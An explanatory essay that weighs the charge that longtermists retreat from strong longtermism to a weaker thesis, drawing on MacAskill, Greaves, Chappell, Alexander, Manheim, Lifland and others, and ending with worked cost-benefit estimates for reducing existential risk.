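# Replies to the charge that longtermists retreat from a strong thesis to a weak one

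## The charge: a radical view presented as a modest one

Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy about how much weight people should give the distant future when deciding what to do now. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good), presented it to general readers in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Several critics objected that the book offered a mild view almost anyone could accept, while a far more radical one lay behind it. Defenders answered that longtermists had been proposing the mild view all along, and that it is enough to justify what they recommend.

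MacAskill distinguishes the two views in an appendix that the Stanford scholars Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali quote against him in *The Long, Long, Long Run*. He defines longtermism as the view that having a good influence on the long-term future is "one of the key moral priorities of our time", and strong longtermism as the view that it is "the moral priority of our time—more important, right now, than anything else". Other writers call the milder view weak longtermism.

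The difference between the two views affects how a good deal of money is spent. A foundation that accepts weak longtermism can pay for both pandemic prevention and anti-malaria bed nets. If it accepts strong longtermism, it has to justify the nets mainly by their effects on people centuries or millennia away. The strong view also entails the weak one, since whatever is the top priority is among the top priorities. Anyone who believes the strong view can therefore assert the weak one sincerely, so critics need to show more than that a longtermist holds both to support the charge.

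### What makes a motte-and-bailey a fault

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, which is dark and damp but easy to defend. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, where people want to live, protected by a ditch that stops only small raids. When a serious attack comes, the inhabitants withdraw to the tower, wait for the attackers to give up, and then return to the land. In an argument, the bailey is the exciting claim someone wants to make but cannot defend well, and the motte is the dull claim they can defend but do not much care about.

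Shackel's targets were postmodernist writers. In his simplest cases, one ambiguous phrase covers both a bold claim and a safe one. He observes that Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann called a book *The Social Construction of Reality*, then remarked early on that they meant the social construction of belief. He objects to "systematic vacillation", in which a doctrine survives only because its holders assert the bold claim when nobody challenges it and retreat to the safe one when somebody does.

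The easiest way to vacillate is to equivocate, using one word in two senses. But people can also move from bailey to motte without changing the meaning of any word, as Shackel explained in a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. A doctrine cannot itself be a fallacy, because it is a body of claims. The fallacy is to offer arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey, most crudely in the form "Motte, therefore Bailey". A longtermist would commit it by persuading an audience that future people matter a great deal and then treating their agreement as permission to put the far future ahead of everything else. A longtermist who is confident of the weak view and inclined towards the strong one does nothing wrong.

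When one person defends the motte and another advances the bailey, adherents sometimes protest that nobody has argued badly. Shackel accepts this as a defence against the accusation of fallacy, which requires a single argument, but not as a defence of the shared doctrine, because the bold adherents still benefit from the cover that the cautious ones provide. This matters for longtermism because the philosopher who writes the measured book and the donor who decides the grants may be different people.

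Critics, in turn, risk attacking a real but unrepresentative holder of a view because that person is easier to beat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to popularise Shackel's term, calls this the weak man and discusses the two together in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. Two people who know both terms can use them to accuse each other indefinitely. Alexander advises giving up the disputed word and arguing about specific claims.

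### Simple premises, large conclusions

Kieran Setiya's essay *The New Moral Mathematics* (*Boston Review*, August 2022) starts from the book's three-line summary of its case: future people count, there may be very many of them, and people today can improve their lives. MacAskill thinks these premises are uncontroversial and adds that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". Setiya agrees that they are simple and says that most people who worry about climate change would accept them. But he objects to where they lead. He calls MacAskill's arguments "quietly radical" and says that MacAskill pursues the premises to "unexpected ends", including the conclusion that people should try to ensure that future civilisation is big.

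Setiya illustrates the radical view with arithmetic. Suppose humanity lasts another million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species, at a tenth of its present population. Then some 8 trillion people are still to come. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing premature extinction has an expected value (the value of the outcome multiplied by its probability) of 8 million lives. Saving a million people today, for certain, has an expected value of one million. A utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total well-being, should therefore take the one-in-a-million chance and let the million die. Setiya describes effective altruism as a "bounded altruism" that respects other people's rights, and he does not say that every effective altruist is a utilitarian. But even a bounded altruist has to ask how to benefit others most, and the same arithmetic applies to that question.

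So Setiya alleges a gap between the premises and the conclusions, and says that "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics fill it. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and whether creating happy ones makes the world better. A reader can accept the three-line summary without accepting any of those claims. This is a serious objection to the argument, but it does not require MacAskill to have retreated from anything or hidden anything, and he gives population ethics a chapter of its own. Julian Baggini, in *Save the Children's Children*, noticed the same gap between three sentences that may seem "boringly obvious" and a moral outlook on which wars, a pandemic and a cost-of-living crisis become details of history.

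### Trivial or evasive

Reich and Manuali go further and accuse MacAskill of concealment. They first note that he defends only the weak thesis in the book, where he writes that he is "just claiming that future people matter significantly" and compares this to caring most about one's own children without ignoring strangers.

He had already argued for much more. In 2019 he and the philosopher Hilary Greaves circulated a working paper, and Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, said outright that they accepted the milder view but would "go further". They defended a claim about value, that in a wide class of decisions the best option comes from the small set with the best effects on the very long run, and a parallel claim about what people ought to choose. Their test case is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 and no favourite cause. Let *t* be the length of the short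 run and *T* the whole period under consideration. Let ΔS and ΔL be the average difference that choosing one action over another makes to expected value, per unit of time, in the short run and in the long run. The total difference between the two actions is then

*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL

Since *T* − *t* is enormously larger than *t*, even a tiny ΔL can determine which action is better. Greaves and MacAskill take the short run to be a century and assume a 1 percent chance that civilisation lasts a billion years at a constant population. That gives an expected future of 10 million years, or 100,000 centuries, so an action aimed at the long run can match the best short-run action by doing only about 1/100,000 as much good per century as that action does in the next one. They call this "a very low bar", but they concede that someone still has to show that people can influence the far future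 at all, and they spend a large part of the paper trying to show it.

This reasoning led to the passage that critics quote most. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". According to Reich and Manuali, a strong longtermist would therefore give little priority to bed nets and the relief of extreme poverty, the causes for which effective altruism became known. On this view, a talented young person should instead work on artificial intelligence or earn money to fund the people who do.

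Greaves and MacAskill then cut the passage from the 2021 version of the paper. For her Vox article *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2022) asked MacAskill why, and he told her they feared it was "misleading" to the public. Samuel thought it captured what happens when someone follows the argument to its logical end. Reich and Manuali infer that the reason for the cut was not philosophical.

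They are probably right about that, but the cut proves less than they want it to. The 2021 paper still has "strong longtermism" in its title. Under its new definition, in the most important decisions people face today, an option can come close to the best overall only if it comes close to the best for the far future, and only if it does much more good then than in the near future. *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, a reader's summary, compares the old and new definitions and finds that they serve much the same purpose. Reich and Manuali themselves quote the new wording when they explain how radical the view is, so the radical claim was still stated openly after the cut. MacAskill also defended strong longtermism by name again, with Greaves and Thornley, in a book chapter called *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*.

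Some evidence does point the other way. The Global Priorities Institute (2021), the Oxford centre that issued the paper, left the deletion out of its list of main changes when it announced the revision. Well before the revision, in 2020, Vaden Masrani had also warned in *Against longtermism* that the draft's reasoning could "squash funding for any charitable cause whatsoever". On balance, it looks as though the two philosophers worried about how the public would hear their thesis but still held it.

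Reich and Manuali's best documentary evidence is a post that MacAskill wrote in 2019 for the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He considered three meanings for the word "longtermism": a particular concern with making the long run go well, the view that long-run outcomes are what people should be most concerned about, and the still stronger view that such outcomes matter overwhelmingly. He gave the unqualified word to the mildest option. He guessed that most people, including policymakers and business leaders, would find it attractive, whereas even supporters of the stronger view found it unintuitive. He also wrote that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if the public accepted the mild version.

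That last remark is awkward for him because it sounds as if he is deciding what it would be useful for other people to believe. It can also be read innocently, as meaning that most of what longtermists want follows from the mild view. And he lists three definitions in a public post and explains which one gets the plain name, which is roughly the opposite of equivocating.

But writers have not used "longtermism" consistently. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, introduce their subject as "Strong longtermism (hereafter, simply longtermism)". The publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an academic collection from Oxford University Press, defines the word in the weak sense, and the collection includes the Greaves and MacAskill paper. Both definitions are explicit, so nobody is being deceptive. Still, a reader who agrees to "longtermism" in one sense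 could easily carry that agreement over to the other, and the critics are entitled to complain about that.

Reich and Manuali argue that MacAskill either endorses strong longtermism, which few readers would accept, and has kept it out of view, or endorses a watered-down version that tells people what they already think. As evidence that people already think this, they cite the long literature on justice between generations and climate activists with and without children. They add that concern for people alive now and in the near future already supports everything MacAskill recommends about artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and climate change. They conclude that "branding and PR concerns" shaped the book, though they credit MacAskill with drawing attention to dangers that deserve it.

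The dilemma leaves out the fairly ordinary possibility that an author finds the strong thesis plausible but thinks the case for the weak one is much more secure, and so writes the book he can defend. Reich and Manuali have a fair reply, which is that such an author owes readers an explanation somewhere more prominent than an appendix. They also identify a real mismatch in tone, and any motte-and-bailey inside the book itself would be there. MacAskill promises a moral revolution, but the thesis he states is that future people matter significantly.

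Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the movement, argues in Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* that MacAskill changed his definition of the word essentially for marketing reasons. MacAskill had first proposed using "longtermism", without a qualifier, for the stronger view, which he considered "probably right", but later used it for the weaker one. Torres sees the same caution in how the book treats digital people, conscious beings living in computer simulations. Greaves and MacAskill had estimated in 2021 that the Milky Way could hold some 10^45 of them, but the book barely mentions them. MacAskill told a questioner on Reddit that he had wanted to discuss them but ran out of space. Torres guesses that he feared sounding crazy.

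In an earlier and sharper criticism, *A harmful idea*, Torres calls the "key moral priority" definition "very misleading", because most people will take it to mean that whoever lives in the future matters as much as people alive now. Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill, Torres says, also count it as a loss if happy people never come to exist. This shift from helping future people to creating them could happen even if nobody mentioned strong longtermism. Torres thus arrives at the same position as Setiya.

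### Insincerity, insufficiency, triviality

The critics run together at least three accusations, and each needs its own evidence.

One accusation is that longtermists are insincere, using the weak thesis to recruit people for the strong one and not really wanting them to stop at the weak one. The naming post, the deleted passage and MacAskill's sympathy for the strong view are relevant to this accusation. Even if some advocates were proven insincere, the weak thesis could still be true, and a reader could still accept it without accepting the strong one.

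The charge of insufficiency is that the movement's actual priorities need the strong thesis, so arguments for the weak one do not support them. Even an honest longtermist could be guilty of this, which is a practical form of Shackel's "Motte, therefore Bailey". Someone can agree that the long-term future is one key priority without agreeing to any particular trade against malaria nets, and MacAskill does not say how much of one to give up for the other. Samuel notes that on the last page of the book, MacAskill asks how much the present should sacrifice for future generations and answers that he does not know. Some of the pressure comes from inside the movement. *A case against strong longtermism* reports Eli Lifland's argument that, if one leaves future generations out, reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is not much more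 effective than the best near-term charity. The book is also an imperfect guide to what longtermists do. According to Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future*, effective altruists who share MacAskill's outlook complained that his priorities did not match those of most longtermists.

Another accusation is that the weak thesis is trivial because it tells nobody anything new. A thesis can be both trivial and insufficient, but Reich and Manuali's argument for triviality weakens the charge of insufficiency. They say that ordinary concern for present people and the near future already leads to MacAskill's conclusions. If so, he does not need strong longtermism to reach them, and it is hard to argue that he is secretly relying on it. To keep both accusations, a critic has to divide the recommendations and argue that common sense supports the moderate ones, such as spending more on pandemic prevention,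 while only the strong thesis could justify moving large sums and many careers away from the global poor.

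## The reply that the modest thesis was the one on offer

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, thinks that people who allege a motte-and-bailey have often made up the bailey themselves. In a blog post from 2023 or later, he calls this the schmotte-and-bailey fallacy. It starts with someone who has long argued for a moderate view. A critic who would rather not discuss that view attributes a more extreme one to them and attacks that instead. When they protest, the critic accuses them of retreating to a mere motte, though it is the view they had argued for all along.

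Chappell's example is effective altruism, whose moderate view he calls beneficentrism. This is the claim that promoting the general good should be one of a person's central projects. Well before he had to deny retreating to this view, Chappell (2022) argued in *Beneficentrism* that it has almost all the important practical implications of utilitarianism and that every sensible moral view ought to share it. He regards it as a truism that most people ignore. He suspects that people change the subject to the problems with utilitarianism because hardly anyone will say aloud that they would rather keep over 90 percent of their income and never think about distant strangers. People on X had told him that the movement's real doctrine was a total impartiality that would break up the United States. He answered that someone who prefers effective charities to ineffective ones can still look after their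 children and do jury duty.

Chappell proposes two tests of whether the accusation is fair. The first is whether the proponent would be satisfied if you joined them in the motte, and the second is whether meeting the commitments of their view requires the bailey you attribute to them. The first test comes from Shackel's image of a castle, where nobody wants to live in the tower. Chappell would be happy if everyone accepted the modest thesis. He also likes utilitarianism and defends it when that is the topic, but he can still pass the test, because people can settle for less than they believe.

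In the post, Chappell defends effective altruism and beneficentrism but does not apply his tests to longtermism. Extending them to longtermism takes some care because beneficentrism, unlike weak longtermism, comes with a fairly definite request.

Chappell does defend longtermism elsewhere. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) discusses it as one of four ideas that provoke hostility to the movement. He says people can reasonably dispute the details of all four, but "the core idea can't reasonably be rejected". For longtermism, the core idea is MacAskill's weak thesis, which Chappell supports by comparing distance in time to distance in space. He calls longtermism "a big tent", and the details open to dispute include whether to work on particular risks, study what the risks are, or promote general progress so that later generations can cope better than this one.

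By the end of his discussion, though, Chappell asks everyone to accept only "the in-principle importance of the long-term future", which is less than he started with. Someone could accept that the far future is enormously important in principle but deny that it is a priority at all, on the grounds that nobody has any idea how to affect it. Chappell also sets aside the question of how effective altruists behave, calling it sociology "of limited philosophical interest". That is reasonable when deciding whether to accept the idea, but a motte-and-bailey is something people do in arguments, so answering the charge requires looking at what longtermists said and when.

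### What MacAskill wanted the word for

The best evidence that longtermists pass the first test is MacAskill's post on the name, *'Longtermism'* (2019). He remarks there that public acceptance of the mild view would achieve most of what longtermists wanted. The post appeared on 25 July, three years before the book.

He had first proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017 for the strong view. He changed his mind partly because of the kind of movement he wanted. Environmentalists say that protecting the environment is important, and feminists say the same of women's rights, but neither group says that its cause always comes first. The creeds he could think of that do say this were ones like totalitarian Marxism and fascism, and he did not want to copy them. He also warned in 2019 that without a minimal definition "longtermism" would end up meaning the strong view, much as many people take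 effective altruism to be applied utilitarianism. Critics later accused him of exploiting this confusion.

Other parts of the discussion sound more like strategy. When commenters asked for a still weaker definition, MacAskill replied that he would be moved most by learning that it would win over many more people, and he pointed to a survey he had run with a colleague, Aron Vallinder. (Another commenter objected that the survey question invited agreement, because few people will say that some human beings matter less than others.) So he was choosing a definition partly by its popularity. But a campaigner who would be content with partial agreement has good reason to ask for it openly. The critics must also show that MacAskill wanted people to accept the mild view so that he could lead them on to the strong one, and he wrote nothing of the kind.

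One complication is that the mild view of 2019 was bolder than the mild view of 2022. MacAskill's minimal definition in 2019 had three parts: people who live in the future matter just as much, morally, as people alive today; society currently favours the living; and we should act to correct this. He resisted weakening the first part to say only that future people matter to some degree, because economists who discount the future by about 1.5 percent a year merely for being later could then accept that part of the definition. At that rate, someone living a century from now counts for about 23 percent as much as someone alive today, and someone living in a thousand years for about a three-millionth. The book, by contrast, is "just claiming" that future people matter significantly. One of the 2019 commenters had suggested the word "significant" as a compromise, and MacAskill explained in a note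 added in November 2021 that he settled on the book's definition "after many discussions". The mild view did become weaker, but this looks more like a philosopher giving way to objections than a retreat under attack.

The other complication concerns when a longtermist would be satisfied. MacAskill accepted that his definition would make longtermism false once society cared about the long term exactly as much as it should, and he said that if society ever cared too much, it would be time to promote "shorttermism". Someone recruiting for the strong view would have little reason to offer that stopping point. But people who accept it can still disagree widely about how much society should care. MacAskill told the commenters that if you add consequentialism (the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters), expected utility theory and a large future that people can affect, you get strong longtermism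 or something stronger.

### Two comments from 2021

In August 2021 David Manheim argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that ordinary longtermism was enough, and he named Toby Ord and MacAskill as typical strong longtermists. Both replied in the comments.

Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, said he did not think he was a proponent of strong longtermism, at least as defined in the early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which included the line about short-run effects as tie-breakers. He compared being a longtermist to being an environmentalist, for whom the environment is a core concern but not the only thing that matters. MacAskill added that he would not defend or promote strong longtermism in his next book, and gave the weak definition he planned to use.

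This was a year before publication, so MacAskill did not come up with the modest thesis in response to reviewers' attacks on the bold one.

Manheim responded by apologising for mischaracterising MacAskill's views and said he was very happy to have misunderstood them. He added that people in the movement had taken the strong view for the mainstream position because they believed its leaders held it, though almost everyone he had discussed it with in detail disagreed with it. But MacAskill had only said what the book would defend, and two months earlier he and Greaves had issued the revised version of a paper arguing for strong longtermism. MacAskill's comment was accurate, yet it left a sympathetic insider with a mistaken idea of what he believed. Members of the general public, who had never heard of the paper, were unlikely to get a more accurate idea from the book.

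Ord's comment goes further because it is about his own views. But he limited it to one definition, and to explain his position he quoted a passage from *The Precipice* where he wrote that our most important role may be how we shape humanity's story. Without the "may", that claim would be close to the strong thesis.

Commenters in the same thread disagreed about whether someone who finds the strong thesis plausible could stop at the weak one because of doubt. One suggested treating moral theories like parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to how likely each is to be right, so that the far future gets only a share of attention. Another pointed out that Ord and MacAskill had argued for a different rule, which multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is correct, and adds up the results. If you give strong longtermism only a 10 percent chance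 of being right and it ranks option A above option B by 1,000 units, while a rival theory with a 90 percent chance ranks B above A by 10, then A wins by 100 to 9. Under this rule, a little credence in the strong view can have most of the effect of believing it. MacAskill may have had good reasons to defend only the weak thesis in print, but his uncertainty would not by itself explain being content with it in practice.

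### How much is a key priority?

Chappell's first test assumes that you can tell when you have joined someone in the motte. Michael Plant (2023), a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, raises a difficulty for this in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. He applies MacAskill's three premises to philosophers instead of future people: philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Presumably it does not follow that improving the lives of philosophers is a key moral priority of our time, and if it did, nearly everything would be one. Plant says this would matter less if MacAskill had defined "key priority" or compared the long term with a rival such as global poverty, but MacAskill did neither.

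A longtermist blogger answered Plant on the Effective Altruism Forum and rejected most of his review, but allowed that this criticism might be fair. He recalled MacAskill saying in podcasts that the right amount to spend was an open question, though clearly far more than the world spends now. He also suspected that MacAskill had been vague on purpose, for instrumental reasons. In his own ideal society, he wrote, schools would teach longtermism to everyone, and everyone would choose a career on longtermist grounds. Virtually all machine learning researchers would work on AI alignment, and every philosopher would work on how to improve the far future. There might even be widespread surveillance, though he was unsure about that. He did not expect such a society to let people die in the street, because a society full of misery would be too unstable to plan ahead.

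This reply is very useful to the critics. The blogger was only guessing about MacAskill's motives, so his guess is weak evidence of insincerity. But by his own account, MacAskill plainly fails the first test. If you told him that you now regarded the long-term future as one key priority among several, he would be pleased but would want much more from you.

"Far more than now" is a useful answer if the world spends almost nothing on its long-term future. You can likewise tell someone who never exercises to exercise more without knowing the ideal amount. Plant's complaint becomes pressing once longtermists ask for resources that could have gone to malaria nets.

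### People who live in the bailey

The strong thesis was discussed publicly. By late 2020 Masrani could point to three podcast episodes about Greaves and MacAskill's draft, numerous blog posts and an active forum discussion, though he later admitted he had been sloppy with the chronology in that passage. The Forum post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* quoted the paper's definition in full and tried to clear up misunderstandings of it.

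The boldest defence came in 2026, when the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argued on the Forum that strong longtermism is correct. He asks readers to imagine discovering vast civilisations in caves, containing nearly everyone who exists, and learning that most of what we do affects them. He argues that the effects on the cave people would then matter most about our actions, and that future people are in the same position. He supposes that a catastrophe would prevent 10^40 future lives, and that $10 billion would cut the risk by one in a million. Each dollar would then reduce the risk by one part in 10^16, which adds 10^24 people in expectation.

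He also denies that strong longtermism is a radical moral view. If eating broccoli somehow caused the torture of a million babies in another galaxy, eating it would be wrong, and this would sound strange only because the facts would be strange. He thinks the moral premise of strong longtermism is equally ordinary, and that the surprising part is how many people our actions might affect.

This argument moves from the motte to the bailey, but it is not the fallacy that Shackel described, because Bentham's Bulldog states the extra premises and anyone can reject them. One commenter did, replying that most people outside a few small groups do not have the same moral concern for the distant future as for the living, and that widely shared premises support only a weaker longtermism. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument works even if future people matter only 0.001 percent as much as present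 people. On his figures it does, since a dollar still buys the equivalent of 10^19 lives. Anyone who accepts this kind of arithmetic and grants that future people matter even slightly has therefore conceded nearly everything. Another commenter questioned the arithmetic, arguing that people have to estimate these expected values and may not be able to tell which actions really have them.

This openness weakens the charge that the movement concealed the strong thesis, since longtermists have defined it, published it and discussed it on podcasts. Critics can still complain about what someone who read only one popular book would learn about it.

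But it also counts against Chappell's diagnosis. In a schmotte-and-bailey the critic invents the bailey, whereas strong longtermism is a real position with its own literature and a number of enthusiastic defenders. Critics can still be wrong about who holds it, as Manheim was about Ord. The claim that the modest thesis was the one on offer is true of *What We Owe the Future* and of "longtermism" as MacAskill redefined the word in 2019. It is false of longtermism in general, because some longtermists offered the strong thesis too, including some who also offered the modest one.

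### A tower that loses its top floor

Scott Alexander's reply rests on how effective altruism's claims support one another, not on what anyone privately believes. Astral Codex Ten's *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* (2022) describes the movement as a building. At the bottom is the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment: if you would wade into a pond to save a child in front of you, you have reason to save a distant one for a similar sacrifice. From there Alexander argues for setting aside a fixed share of your resources, traditionally 10 percent, and using it as effectively as possible. Higher floors hold claims about particular causes, such as wild animals or AI, and rejecting these leaves the lower floors standing. Alexander says that someone who thinks AI risk is stupid may be right, but that this is no reason to oppose effective altruism.

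Alexander is writing about effective altruism as a whole, and he tells doubters to retreat down the tower of assumptions as far as they need to. The journalist Freddie deBoer had complained that the movement's good ideas were too obvious to be credited to it and that its distinctive ideas were terrible. Reich and Manuali say much the same about MacAskill. Alexander replies by asking why so few people help the poor if doing so is so obvious. Chappell gives the same answer when he calls the modest thesis a truism that people neglect.

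The tower metaphor fits longtermism rather well. The weak thesis, that the long-term future is a key priority, is the lower floor, and it could still be true even if a critic refuted the tie-breaker passage.

Alexander also raises the obvious objection in his own Astral Codex Ten essay. An imaginary opponent accuses him of a "sneaky equivocation", using one name for a flawed community and for altruism itself to deflect all possible criticism. Alexander answers "You caught me", then asks whether the opponent gives 10 percent of their income to the world's poorest people, and if not, why not. The answer is a joke, but in it he admits the equivocation and says that it matters less than what the opponent ought to be doing. When the opponent concedes and starts donating 10 percent, Alexander replies that they should give more effectively. Effectiveness was part of the basic position all along,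 but a suspicious reader will notice that Alexander asks for more as soon as the opponent accepts it.

The question about the 10 percent works because it sets a definite standard, and anyone who meets it has clearly done something. Weak longtermism sets no such standard. The tower also doesn't show which floor a given grant or career depends on. If funding to reduce existential risk depends on the top floor, showing that the lower floors would stand without it does little to defend that funding.

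## The reply that the modest thesis is enough to support longtermist priorities

A grant to reduce existential risk is easier to justify without the strong thesis when such work gets little money. If governments spent a tenth of world income on preventing pandemics, anyone asking for more would have to show how much future people matter. Governments actually spend very little, so giving the future almost any weight is a reason to spend more. Manheim made this argument in the 2021 post that drew the replies from Ord and MacAskill.

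Manheim found both of the usual positions hard to believe. At the extreme, strong longtermism could justify almost any atrocity for a minuscule cut in long-term risk, while ordinary economic discounting makes a candy bar today worth more than everything that happens to humanity from 10,000 years on. He proposed discounting as people normally do while also placing a separate and significant value on the long-term future. He very tentatively suggested giving the near and long term about equal weight, but did not think the exact split mattered much, because any non-trivial weight on the far future would be a big change.

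The split also brings back ordinary cost-benefit tests. Under the strong thesis, Manheim wrote, there is a clear case for any measure expected to reduce existential risk, and an opponent can only reply that it would increase the risk. Once the near term has its own share of value, the opponent can also reply that the measure costs too much. This is slightly overstated, since a strong longtermist with a limited budget still has to choose the best way to help the far future. But the near-term benefits of malaria nets hardly count in that choice, and critics care most about comparisons with measures like these.

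In a 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill agreed that, at current levels of spending, "strong longtermism recommends the same actions most of the time". He preferred to promote weak longtermism partly for this reason and partly because he was more confident of it. He added that he got nervous about promoting anything except what longtermists fundamentally believe or a weaker version that is "on track" to it. A critic could fairly quote this comment, which comes closer than his 2019 remarks to treating the weak thesis as a step towards the strong one.

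### Arguing from people now alive

MacAskill was commenting on Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), a post that left future people out almost entirely. It cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10 percent chance of AI powerful enough to transform society by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052. If you are under about 50, Alexander wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill you and everyone you know. He saw no need to start by asking people how much they care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

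Alexander thought longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree about what to do. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice of a kind that he said almost never comes up. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other has a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive now, and only someone who counts later generations will clearly prefer the chance of preventing the war.

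Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). Nanda did not really identify as a longtermist and gave distant future people significantly less weight than people alive today. He argued that two claims are enough to support effective altruism's main conclusions: that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1 percent chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 percent. But he granted that someone could accept both claims and still reasonably think global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. One commenter thought this concession reversed his conclusion, because longtermism might be what settles which problem is bigger. Another pointed out that a 1 percent risk is not enough without a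 good plan for reducing it, and that careless work on AI or biology could make things worse.

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland compared the cost of saving a life through different causes, counting only people alive now. Lifland estimated that it costs $375 by reducing AI risk, $1,000 by preventing the worst pandemics and $4,500 through global health charities such as those that distribute bed nets. Improving animal welfare cost the equivalent of $450 per human life. At face value, reducing AI risk is 12 times as cost-effective as distributing bed nets. But Lifland thought the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, and so treated the options as roughly equal. The AI figure, for instance, relies on an old estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that did not make clear whether a 1 percent reduction meant one percentage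 point or one hundredth of the existing risk. Lifland assumed the latter. Lifland also found it suspicious that people who care about future generations as much as people alive today would end up working on the same thing as people who do not care about future generations at all.

Alexander replied that nobody sets priorities by numbers this rough. He said his own longtermism was something like the intuition that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that the original post had not mentioned this intuition, and that a pitch which leaves it out is to some extent intellectually dishonest. I think Lifland is right. Someone who uses the argument from people now alive while relying on a different reason is retreating to a position even easier to defend than weak longtermism.

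### A worked example

For example, suppose a donor can save a life for $4,000, and someone offers them a project that would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. How much should the donor be willing to pay for it?

If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the project saves 8 million lives in expectation, so the donor should pay at most $32 billion. Under Manheim's equal weighting, the far future counts as much as the people now alive, so the limit doubles to $64 billion. *Paper summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's argument on the Forum, reports that they think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. At 10^24, the project saves 10^21 lives in expectation and the limit is $4 × 10^24, or about 40 billion years of world output at today's level.

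The table applies these limits to four projects. The costs of two come from Lifland's best guesses. The cost of the third comes from a published estimate, which Lifland cites as conservative, that $250 billion would cut pandemic risk by a hundredth of its level, or 0.03 percentage points if the risk is 3 percent. The fourth project, which costs $50 billion, is invented.

| Project | Cost of a 0.1-point cut | Living people only (limit $32bn) | Equal weight for the far future (limit $64bn) | 10^24 future lives |
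|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3bn | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pandemic prevention, best guess | $8bn | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Invented project | $50bn | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pandemic prevention, conservative estimate | $833bn | Fail | Fail | Pass |

On Manheim's weighting, the weak thesis only doubles the first limit, which changes the result for only the invented project. The cheap projects already pass without it, and the expensive one still falls far short. For the conservative pandemic estimate to pass, the future would have to be worth about 25 times as much as everyone now alive.

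Someone could believe that and still reject the strong thesis. In a comment collected under Lifland's post, a writer for the 80,000 Hours newsletter guessed that making existential risk the top priority requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, which the commenter called "moderate weight on longtermism". Manheim's weight was one times the present. Because these weights differ so much, it matters that MacAskill never said how much priority a "key priority" should get.

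Two other comments suggest that the argument from living people is weaker than the table makes it look. The $32 billion limit is too high if the risk is spread over a century, because many people now alive will die of other causes before any catastrophe. The cost of reducing the risk will also rise as donors fund the best projects. The 80,000 Hours writer guessed that the first full percentage point of reduction might cost $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more, which would leave only a small advantage over the best global health charities.

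### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue, without relying on longtermism, that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument draws on the fact that governments already pay far more than $4,000 to save a life. Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy, and Thornley, a philosopher then at the Global Priorities Institute, circulated the chapter in 2024 and later updated it with figures for 2025.

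Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade from Ord's estimates for the coming century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war). They propose measures for the United States, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

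Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The measures would therefore save at least

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500

The government spending that Shulman and Thornley propose would save about 181,000 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7 percent a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the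 costs.

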